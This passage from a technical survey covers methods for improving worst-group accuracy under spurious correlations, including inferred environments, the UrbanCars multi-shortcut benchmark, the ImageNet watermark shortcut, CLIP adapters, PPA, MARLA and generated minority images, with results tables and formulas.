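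A random linear classifier on the same features avoided most of the problem, because its mistakes depend less on which labels are wrong. Images with similar backgrounds have similar features, so even a random boundary tends to separate some of them from the rest. The CelebA result varied by about five points between runs.

Inferred environments can reveal a weak group only if they contain different shares of it. Suppose the minority makes up a share *m*<sub>1</sub> of a class in one environment and *m*<sub>2</sub> in the other, and a model is equally accurate on a given group in both. The two accuracies then differ by

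$$A_1-A_2=(m_2-m_1)\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{maj}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{min}}\right).$$

The environments EIIL inferred differed in minority share by 50.5 percentage points for waterbirds and 14.1 for blond people. A model with the group accuracies of Liu and colleagues' ERM networks would therefore differ in accuracy between environments by 12.0 and 5.9 points. On the toxic class of CivilComments, the minority share differed by only 0.8 percentage points, so even a 20-point accuracy gap between groups would make the environments differ in accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In two of the MultiNLI classes, the shares differed by only one to two percentage points. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore limit EVaLS to datasets with a strong spurious correlation, and did not report scores for it on CivilComments or MultiNLI.

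The method also inherits EIIL's assumption that the first network relies on the shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues acknowledge that EVaLS only counteracts whatever the network has learned to rely on, without identifying which attribute is spurious. If the network relies on the core feature, selecting models by their performance on the worst environment can favour one that uses that feature less.

### Selecting with a deliberately weak classifier

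Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, also divide the validation set by a biased network's predictions, but they limit how much that network can learn from the labels. They first train its features by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels, commonly by teaching a network to match two altered versions of the same image. They then freeze the features and fit only a linear classifier to the class labels.

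Let *V<sub>y,b</sub>* be the validation examples with true label *y* that the biased network assigns to class *b*. With *K* classes, the score of a candidate model *f* is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}_{V_{y,b}}(f).$$

On Waterbirds, the waterbirds that the biased network misclassifies as landbirds should mostly be those on land. This set affects the score as much as the much larger set of correctly classified waterbirds. For tasks with few classes, including Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest of the *K*² accuracies instead of the average.

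The biased network also helps to train the final model, through a technique called logit adjustment. During training, the final model's score *h<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) for each class receives an extra term:

$$p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\left(h_y(x)+\eta\,\ln\hat p(y\mid b)\right).$$

Here *p̂*(*y* | *b*) estimates how often class *y* is correct when the biased network predicts *b*, and η controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 5% of the images that the biased network calls landbirds are actually waterbirds. With η = 1, the extra terms are −3.0 for "waterbird" and −0.05 for "landbird". During training, the model's own score for "waterbird" must then be at least 2.9 higher than its score for "landbird" to classify a waterbird in that set correctly, so the model needs strong evidence from the bird. The extra terms are removed at test time.

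The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels for training or tuning. A related logit-correction method tuned with group labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%. Tsirigotis and colleagues list ERM at 72.6% and 47.2% as a baseline without group labels, but these scores come from ERM models that Liu and colleagues tuned with group labels. The method's real gain over ERM without such labels is probably larger.

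With two classes, grouping examples by label and the biased network's prediction is the same as separating correct from incorrect predictions within each class, which failed on CelebA in Ghaznavi and colleagues' test. The two results are not directly comparable because the final training methods differ, but the quality of the biased network may be an important reason why the results differ.

Tsirigotis and colleagues ran two hyperparameter searches over the same settings, using corrupted photographs in ten classes where the type of corruption matched the class in 99% of training images. In one search the biased network had self-supervised features, and in the other they trained the whole network on class labels. The correlation between the selected models' validation scores and their accuracy on balanced test groups was 0.82 with self-supervised features and 0.69 without them.

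A network trained only on class labels may fit the whole training set and also classify most validation examples correctly. Nearly every validation example then falls into a set where the label *y* equals the prediction *b*, and the validation score approaches ordinary accuracy. The linear classifier avoids this only if the frozen features make the shortcut easier to use than the core feature, which a developer can't verify directly without group labels.

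Even true group labels can't guide selection when a group is missing from the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues showed this on a task of recognising the shape of coloured objects photographed on a robotic arm. Each shape appeared in only three of six colours in the training and validation data but in all six at test time, and 50% of test images showed familiar combinations. Average accuracy over the test groups was close to that share, at 47.7% for ERM and 46.0% for group DRO with full group labels. Their method reached 80.5%, which they attribute to self-supervised pretraining rather than better identification of the colour bias.

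## When reducing one shortcut increases reliance on another

Most experiments described so far involve one spurious attribute. Ordinary photographs contain several possible cues, such as the background, nearby objects and printed text, and a method that stops a network from using one can make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) named this effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

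### UrbanCars and its three gaps

To study two cues at once, Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car is pasted onto an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images. So does the object, independently of the background. Each class has 4,000 training images:

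| Background | Object | Share | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| mismatched | matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| matches | mismatched | 4.75% | 190 |
| mismatched | mismatched | 0.25% | 10 |

The two classes make eight groups, which are equal in size in the validation and test sets.

Worst-group accuracy usually comes from a group in which both cues are mismatched, so it says little about how much a network relies on each. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Let *A*<sub>ID</sub> be the in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their training shares. Let *A*<sub>B</sub>, *A*<sub>O</sub> and *A*<sub>BO</sub> be the accuracies, averaged over the two classes, when only the background, only the object, or both are mismatched. Then

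$$\text{background gap}=A_B-A_{ID},\quad \text{object gap}=A_O-A_{ID},\quad \text{combined gap}=A_{BO}-A_{ID}.$$

ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82.3% on images with only a misleading background, by 11.2 points to 86.4% on images with only a misleading object, and by 69.2 points to 28.4% on images with both. The combined drop is much larger than the sum of the other two because, when only one cue is misleading, the other still points to the right answer.

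### Group labels for one cue or for both

Li and colleagues trained models with four methods, using labels for the background, the object or both. They also used these labels to decide when to stop training. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cues. Each cell gives the background, object and combined gaps in points.

| Method | Background labels | Object labels | Both |
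|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −4.2 / −26.9 / −56.5 | −31.4 / −0.5 / −54.9 | −10.9 / −3.6 / −16.4 |
| Group subsampling | +1.3 / −36.4 / −35.8 | −60.2 / +2.5 / −62.4 | −4.7 / −0.3 / −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | −9.8 / −13.6 / −58.9 | −19.1 / −8.6 / −64.9 | −10.7 / −6.9 / −45.2 |
| Domain-independent training | +2.2 / −27.0 / −25.2 | −36.1 / +2.8 / −35.8 | −2.2 / −1.0 / +0.4 |

With labels for one cue, every method narrowed that cue's gap but made the other gap wider than ERM's. Subsampling with object labels had the worst effect, lowering accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 82.2% to 32.9%. Yet the combined gap narrowed in all eight cases, so testing only on images with two misleading cues would have shown an improvement.

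When the methods had labels for both cues, all their gaps were smaller than ERM's. A method can have a small gap and still do poorly on images with misleading cues if its in-distribution accuracy is low. Subsampling had a smaller combined gap than group DRO, but its in-distribution accuracy was only 71.1%. It therefore classified only 64.8% of images with two misleading cues correctly, compared with 75.2% for group DRO.

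Last-layer retraining reached only 44.5% on those images, even with both sets of labels, probably because Li and colleagues fitted the new layer to a balanced subset of only 80 training images. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, fitted it to the validation set, which has 125 images per group, and reached 90.6%.

### Why the other gap widens

Balancing on one cue leaves the other as predictive as before. If training gives equal weight to the four combinations of car and background, the background matches the car only half the time, but the object still matches 95% of the time. Subsampling to 200 images in each of the four groups also discards most of the images that contradict the object cue, reducing them from 200 per class to about 20.

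The network also loses a cue that sometimes helped. For example, in an image of an urban car in an alley next to a cow, the alley offsets the misleading cow only if the network uses backgrounds.

Alavi works this out for a linear model with independent cues. Suppose the core feature points to the right class with probability *p*, and cue *j* matches the class with probability ρ<sub>j</sub>. Their strengths are

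$$s_c=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad s_j=\ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

With unlimited data, logistic regression gives an image whose core feature is intact the margin

$$M=s_c+\sum_{\text{matching}}s_j-\sum_{\text{mismatched}}s_j,$$

and classifies it correctly if *M* is positive. A cue drops out of the sums once training has made it uninformative, which Alavi calls covering the cue. Each UrbanCars cue has a strength of ln 19 = 2.94. The table assumes *p* = 0.9, which gives the core feature a strength of 2.20.

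| Misleading cues in the image | Neither cue covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Covering the background makes the model misclassify the "object only" images, which it previously classified correctly. In general, covering a matching cue has this effect on a group when 0 < *M* ≤ *s<sub>j</sub>*. The lowest margin still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as more cues are covered. At *p* = 0.97, the core feature has a strength of 3.48, enough to outweigh one remaining cue, so covering every cue is not always necessary.

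Alavi tested the theory on deep networks by adding four artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs and training networks with every subset of the cues covered. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the direction the theory predicts. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%.

Labelling every cue soon becomes impractical for group-based methods, because each added cue doubles the number of groups. A third UrbanCars cue with the same 95% match rate would make 16 groups, and the smallest would contain half a training image on average. In Alavi's four-cue experiment, the smallest groups were almost always empty, and worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for group DRO and 43.6% for last-layer retraining.

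### Cues learned at different times

Methods that infer groups from a first model's mistakes face a further problem. A network may not learn all its shortcuts at the same time, so which images it misclassifies can depend on when its training stops. After one epoch of ERM on UrbanCars, the network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the co-occurring object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

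| Method | First model's training | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | throughout | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

Training for one extra epoch switched which of the two cues Just Train Twice and EIIL corrected. Li and colleagues used validation labels for both cues to decide when to stop training the final models, so even these results depended on knowing what the cues were.

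Adding a second biased network to Learning from Failure, so that each biased network might learn a different cue, left all three gaps slightly worse than ERM's. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores and uses no group labels in training, had a better combined gap (−36.1) than any method in the table but barely changed the background gap.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

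ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a semi-transparent Chinese watermark added to every image. The ImageNet-W gap is the resulting change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes. The carton gap is the change in accuracy on the carton class alone, which is positive if the watermark helps the model recognise cartons.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap |
|---|---|---|---|
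| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, pretrained by filling in hidden image patches | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 85.7% | −4.9 | +8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, pretrained on 2 billion captioned images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The gaps averaged −10.7 and +26.7 over the 19 models in the main comparison. Larger models and more pretraining data often reduced the effect but never removed it. CLIP shows the effect without any training on ImageNet labels, perhaps because its web data also contain watermarked cartons.

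The carton gap is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop in accuracy, although it was measured on only 50 photographs. The overall drop includes other errors, such as those caused by text covering the object. For example, one CLIP model lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. The size of the drop also depends on the text used. ResNet-50 lost 26.6 points with the chosen Chinese characters but 6.4 with the English word "shortcut".

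### A last layer for each cue

One remedy is to edit the training images so that each known cue no longer correlates with the label. But an edit aimed at one cue can leave another intact or strengthen it. For example, style transfer, which replaces a photograph's texture, often makes the carton watermark more visible.

Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble therefore trains one final layer on the original images and another for each type of edit. A further classifier estimates the probability *P*(*d* | *x*) that image *x* resembles type *d*, and the model combines the layers' scores *h<sub>d</sub>*:

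$$h(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,h_d(z(x)).$$

In an ImageNet experiment, a ResNet-50's features were kept fixed and only the final layers were trained. The texture gap is the drop in accuracy on style-transferred images, and the background gap is the drop when backgrounds come from a random class instead of the same class as the object.

| Training images | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
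|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| With watermark edits | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| With texture edits | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| With background edits | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

The ensemble narrowed all four gaps. The side effects of the single edits are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because the carton gap's rise from 30 to 36 reflects a difference of three photographs.

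On UrbanCars, the ensemble had gaps of −2.1 and −2.7 for the individual cues and −5.9 for both combined. It was right on 90.8% of images with two misleading cues, although none of its edits changed both cues at once. Most of that gain came from training the features as well, since the combined gap was −43.3 when they were frozen. The method needs no group labels, but the developer must know the cues and be able to edit them. For their edits, Li and colleagues used masks that marked the exact outline of each car and object.

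### Spreading attention without a list of cues

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without identifying them. It trains two transformers, networks that assign attention weights to words or image patches. The first has an extra loss term that penalises confident mistakes. The second learns from the labels and the first model's outputs. During the second model's training, the method hides a random 10% to 20% of attention positions and pulls the remaining weights towards the first model's, so that the second can't depend on one small region.

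Zhao and colleagues tested MiMu on photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, each with its own watermark in training. They preferred this to UrbanCars, where pasted objects have a fixed size and position.

| Test images | Ordinary training | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Random background | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Random watermark | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Both random | 74.2% | 78.7% |

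MiMu improved accuracy under all three changes, while Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and EIIL stayed within one point of ordinary training. Either half of MiMu alone gave most of the gain.

The results on text were less consistent. The task was to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and both duplicate and non-duplicate test pairs shared many words. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on non-duplicates but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on duplicates, so part of the change came from the model answering "not duplicate" more often. The average of the two rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. A reweighting method that used word overlap as a known shortcut averaged 69.9%.

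### Finding and editing several cues

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), looks for edits that affect the current model and trains against them:

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background, and apply them to held-out images.
2. Keep the types that change the model's scores more than harmless edits, such as flipping the image, do.
3. Check a sample of the edited images, and drop any type that too often changes the core feature.
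4. Retrain with the remaining edits applied to every training image, and repeat until no new type passes.

The second step uses changes in scores because a prediction may stay the same when several cues support it. With eight artificial cues, a test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight in every run.

The table gives Alavi's UrbanCars results.

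| Method | Group labels | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Sebra | validation | −4.3 | −12.5 | −21.3 | 67.7% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
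| ShortcutProbe | none | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| PEEL | none | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

Sebra ranks training examples by how strongly they follow shortcuts. It aims to handle several shortcuts at once, but it still widened the object gap. ShortcutProbe learns which directions in the feature space act as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer. It used no group labels, but it had the advantage of retraining on validation images in which both cues were already balanced.

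PEEL's lead depends on exact edits. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars from separate image layers, so the program could replace a background or object exactly. When AI models proposed and made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs. Many of the generated edits did not change the shortcut. On the benchmarks where Alavi could check this, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits switched the background to the other type.

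Edits that alter the core feature do more harm while some cues remain uncovered. In the linear model, every group stays correct only if the share of such edits is below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}},$$

where *R* is the total strength of the uncovered cues. At *p* = 0.97, the limit is 2.1% with one UrbanCars cue uncovered and 50% with both covered. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with photo-agency watermarks as a second cue. When training covered only the background and 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

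### The disagreement over SPARE

SPARE, which clusters a network's early outputs, reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on UrbanCars in its own paper. Alavi's re-run found 22.9% with the optimizer settings shared by all methods and 32.3% with SPARE's published settings, compared with 20.0% for ERM. Having two cues is unlikely to be the main reason, because the results also disagree on benchmarks with one:

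| Benchmark | SPARE's paper | Re-run, shared settings | Re-run, SPARE's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.6% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | 90.3% | 45.4% | 20.6% |
| UrbanCars | 76.9% | 22.9% | 32.3% |

The optimizer probably explains part of the UrbanCars difference. Alavi found that with the shared settings, early outputs did not separate the minority groups. The learning rate can also affect the final network directly. Barsbey (2025) reports in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that high rates make networks less dependent on spurious correlations. But using SPARE's settings recovered only 9 of the 54 missing points on UrbanCars and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. On CelebA, Alavi also cut training from 50 epochs to 20.

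The code may differ too. Alavi re-implemented SPARE from the paper because no code had been released. The official repository, BigML-CS-UCLA's *SPARE*, still showed only "Coming soon!" in June 2024. However, the same research group's software package for studying spurious correlations, SpuCo, includes SPARE. Running that version would show whether the re-implementation is at fault.

Differences in group labels and tuning are another likely cause. SPARE's paper used validation group labels to choose the epoch at which to cluster. Alavi reused that epoch, ran no hyperparameter search and kept the model from the final training epoch. Similarly, Li and colleagues used labels for both cues to decide when to stop training EIIL, which beat ERM by 22 points on images with two misleading cues. In Alavi's re-run, which used no group labels for EIIL, the lead was 5 points.

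The scores may also measure different things. The re-run's 22.9% and 32.3% are accuracies on the worst of eight groups. Its accuracy with both cues mismatched was 39.2% and 52.6% when averaged over the two classes, as in Li and colleagues' combined gap. If the 76.9% is also such an average, the difference under SPARE's own settings is 24 points rather than 45. The re-run is therefore better evidence of how SPARE performs on a new dataset without tuning than of the best it can achieve.

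## Fine-tuning large pre-trained models for the worst group

Many developers now start from a large model that another organisation has trained on web data. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images. It has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Retraining such a model is expensive, and some developers can only obtain its embeddings through a paid service, so most methods keep nearly all the weights frozen. Developers also can't rebalance the pre-training data, but they can describe a class or a spurious attribute in words and use the text encoder to embed the description.

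### Classifying with text alone

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. The developer embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class, and the model picks the class whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested this zero-shot classification with 11 models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder averaged 92.2% but scored 36.6% on its worst group.

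Naming the background in the phrase as well raised that figure to 55.9%, but the same approach lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 74.0% to 70.8%. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that it also lowered accuracy on Waterbirds, from 54.2% to 46.4%, with the same type of model. Describing the spurious attribute therefore does not reliably help, and even the zero-shot baseline differs by 18 points between the two papers.

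Fitting a linear classifier to the frozen embeddings by ERM greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, to 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA. The classifier had learned the spurious correlation in the new training data.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré instead trained an adapter, a small two-layer network that transforms each image embedding *u* before the comparison with the class embeddings:

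$$z=W_2\,\sigma(W_1u),$$

where σ sets negative values to zero. An adapter trained by ERM reached 60.8% on Waterbirds but only 36.1% on CelebA. Zhang and Ré found that poor worst-group accuracy went with large distances between the embeddings of different groups in the same class, so they added a loss that pulls those groups together.

The loss is nearly the same as in Correct-n-Contrast, but it uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions instead of those from a trained first model. Each anchor is an image that CLIP misclassifies, its positives are images of the same class that CLIP gets right, and its negatives are the closest images from other classes. Training also includes a cross-entropy loss, with the misclassified images upsampled to equal the number of correctly classified ones.

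Zhang and Ré's adapter raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The adapter has 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as an ordinary ResNet-50. It needs no group labels for training, but Zhang and Ré used them on the validation set for tuning.

The contrastive loss may explain only part of the CelebA gain. Last-layer retraining with groups inferred from the same zero-shot mistakes reached 89.6% on CelebA, though only 63.9% at best on Waterbirds. On two benchmarks whose groups were subtypes or data sources rather than combinations of class and spurious attribute, the ERM adapter beat the contrastive one by about eight points.

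### Project-Probe-Aggregate

CLIP's zero-shot mistakes are a rough guide to the minority groups. On Waterbirds they included 26 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, with a precision of 15.6%. Zhu and colleagues' method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), uses text to build a more biased classifier:

1. Remove the class descriptions from every image embedding, and train a linear classifier on what is left.
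2. Split each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the complete embeddings to predict these inferred groups, with a correction for their sizes.
4. Add up the weights of the groups in each class to obtain a classifier for the original labels.

For the first step, let the rows of *Z* be the text embeddings of the class names. The projection

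$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

deletes the part of an image embedding that lies along those descriptions. A classifier trained on Π*x* has less information about the bird and so relies more on the background. To see why, code the bird and the background as +1 or −1, and suppose they agree in 95% of images. A linear regression of the label on both gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. If the bird is removed, the background's weight rises to 0.9. In practice the projection deletes only two directions on Waterbirds, so some information about the bird probably survives.

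This biased classifier found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land with a precision of 44.3%, which works out to about 100 flagged images. Just Train Twice found 44 with a precision of 24.1%, or over 180 flagged images.

The size correction in the third step is a logit adjustment like that of Tsirigotis and colleagues, but based on group sizes. If β̂<sub>g</sub> is the share of the training data in inferred group *g*, then

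$$p(g\mid x)\propto\exp\left(w_g\cdot x+\tau\ln\hat\beta_g\right).$$

With τ = 1 and perfectly inferred groups, the extra term would be −4.5 for waterbirds on land and −0.3 for landbirds on land. As before, the extra terms apply only during training. Because the scores are linear, summing the group weights within a class gives the same result as summing the group scores, so the final model can classify an image without inferring its group.

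Zhu and colleagues present this rule as optimal for the average of the group error rates. But scores are logarithms, and minimising that error requires adding the size-corrected probabilities themselves. If these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.01 for the two waterbird groups and 0.22 for each landbird group, adding them gives "waterbird" (0.56 against 0.44), while adding their logarithms gives "landbird" (−5.2 against −3.0). The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

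The table gives Zhu and colleagues' worst-group accuracies. ViT-L/14 is a larger image encoder. Every method except zero-shot classification trains on frozen CLIP embeddings.

| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 54.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ERM | no | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
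| Just Train Twice | no | 61.7% | 60.2% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Contrastive adapter | no | 83.7% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| PPA | no | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

PPA's lead over contrastive adapters is about one point or less except on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Its clearer advantage is its smaller size, as the group classifier has 4,096 weights, or 0.016% of the 25.6 million parameters that Zhu and colleagues count in CLIP's ResNet-50 (they report less than 0.01% in their abstract).

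With the ResNet-50, the size correction alone raised worst-group accuracy to 81.6% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. Adding the projection raised it by another 2.7 and 21.1 points, respectively. Replacing the inferred groups with true group labels would have added only 2.5 and 0.4 points more, so the inferred groups were good enough for this training method.

PPA needs no group labels for training, but Zhu and colleagues selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. One action-recognition benchmark had no validation set, so they used the model from the last epoch. On that benchmark, PPA scored 76.8% with the ResNet-50, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot classification and 58.5% for Just Train Twice.

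A large pre-trained model is not necessarily a better starting point. Deep feature reweighting reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, higher than any method in the table, using an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the task. However, it fitted its last layer to validation data with group labels.

### Correcting a few directions

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also change very few parameters, but without using text. They train a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and look for the feature directions associated with its errors on the other 20%. To do this, they weight the held-out examples as in automatic feature reweighting, but without class balancing.

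The method, MARLA, then computes the covariance matrix of the features with these weights and keeps its *k* leading eigenvectors *V<sub>k</sub>*, the directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most. It leaves the ERM scores *f*(*x*) in place and adds a correction:

$$f_{\mathrm{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Training adjusts only the matrix *A*, which starts at zero. With ten directions and two classes, *A* has 20 entries, compared with 4,096 weights in a new last layer for a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the rows without group labels, the settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy.

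| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| MARLA | no | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 75.3% |
| MARLA | yes | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

Using group labels for tuning added at most 2.2 points, far less than it did for Just Train Twice. Restricting the correction also helped, since fine-tuning the whole last layer with the same approach gave only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert.

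In the clinical experiments, worst-group accuracy depended heavily on how the groups were defined. On a registry of heart patients, ERM was 92.5% accurate on its worst age-and-sex group but detected only 2.3% of the patients with the outcome. When Gourabathina and colleagues also split the groups by outcome, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 1.3% and MARLA's was 72.2%.

The MARLA experiments covered image networks, BERT and small networks for tabular data, but not CLIP or a large language model. With the larger ResNet-152, MARLA scored 81.5% on Waterbirds, nine points above ERM but below its result with a ResNet-50.

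### Generating images for rare groups

A developer can generate more minority images instead of adapting a classifier to the few available. *SAGE* (September 2026) does this without group labels. It clusters the CLIP embeddings of the training images within each class and gives each cluster a new word in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It then fine-tunes the generator to associate each word with the look of its cluster, so a prompt can combine "waterbird" with the word for a cluster of forest scenes.

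SAGE merges clusters whose words have ended up with similar embeddings, then generates as many images as the original training set contains, favouring small clusters. If merged cluster *m* has *N<sub>m</sub>* training images, its share of the new ones is

$$\frac{N_m^{-1}}{\sum_j N_j^{-1}}.$$

SAGE trains a ResNet-50 on both the original and generated images. The generator also produces a small set with equal numbers of images from every merged cluster, and SAGE retrains the last layer on this set. The table shows the two uses of generated images separately.

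| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with untargeted generated images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| ERM with SAGE's images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM on original images, last layer retrained on generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced images. Adding generated images to the training set helps less, and images from a generator prompted only with class names barely help. The retraining results are for the best of three set sizes. The other sizes lowered the Waterbirds score by up to 4.5 points, a drop that a developer without group labels could not measure directly.

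Generation still requires some information about the spurious attribute, even if nobody names it. SAGE relies on CLIP's embeddings to separate images by that attribute. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster shared a background, but treating each class as one cluster would give 86.0%. The corresponding figures are 98.2% and 58.0% on CelebA, and 72.5% and 63.2% on MetaShift. The clusters are therefore strong evidence that CLIP separates gender, but much weaker evidence that it separates the objects in MetaShift.

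Other generators get this information in different ways. ASPIRE uses a language model to find candidate cues in image captions, and reached 78.7% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA without group-labelled data. DDB locates the cue with a text-prompted segmentation model and selects models on a group-balanced validation set. It reached 93.0% and 85.8%. Clustered DreamBooth starts from known groups and reached 88.1% and 84.1%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* also needs group labels, because it finishes with group DRO.

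### Language models and reward models

There is little direct evidence on whether group DRO, group balancing or last-layer retraining reduces a measured shortcut in large language models. Fodeh and colleagues tested group DRO on Llama models, but their experiments had no spurious attribute. *UNMASK* (2026) tested last-layer retraining on known text shortcuts, but with the much smaller BERT and RoBERTa. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was about 72% with both models. On sentence-pair inference, the method did no better than ERM. The paper attributes this to grammatical cues spread across all three classes, which a new last layer can't reweight.

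*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) measured a shortcut's effect on large models. It trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of examples contained a spurious cue. After direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy on one instruction-following task was 40.1% with 10% spurious data and 37.1% with 90%. All three models did worse with more spurious data, but the study compared standard training methods, not worst-group ones.

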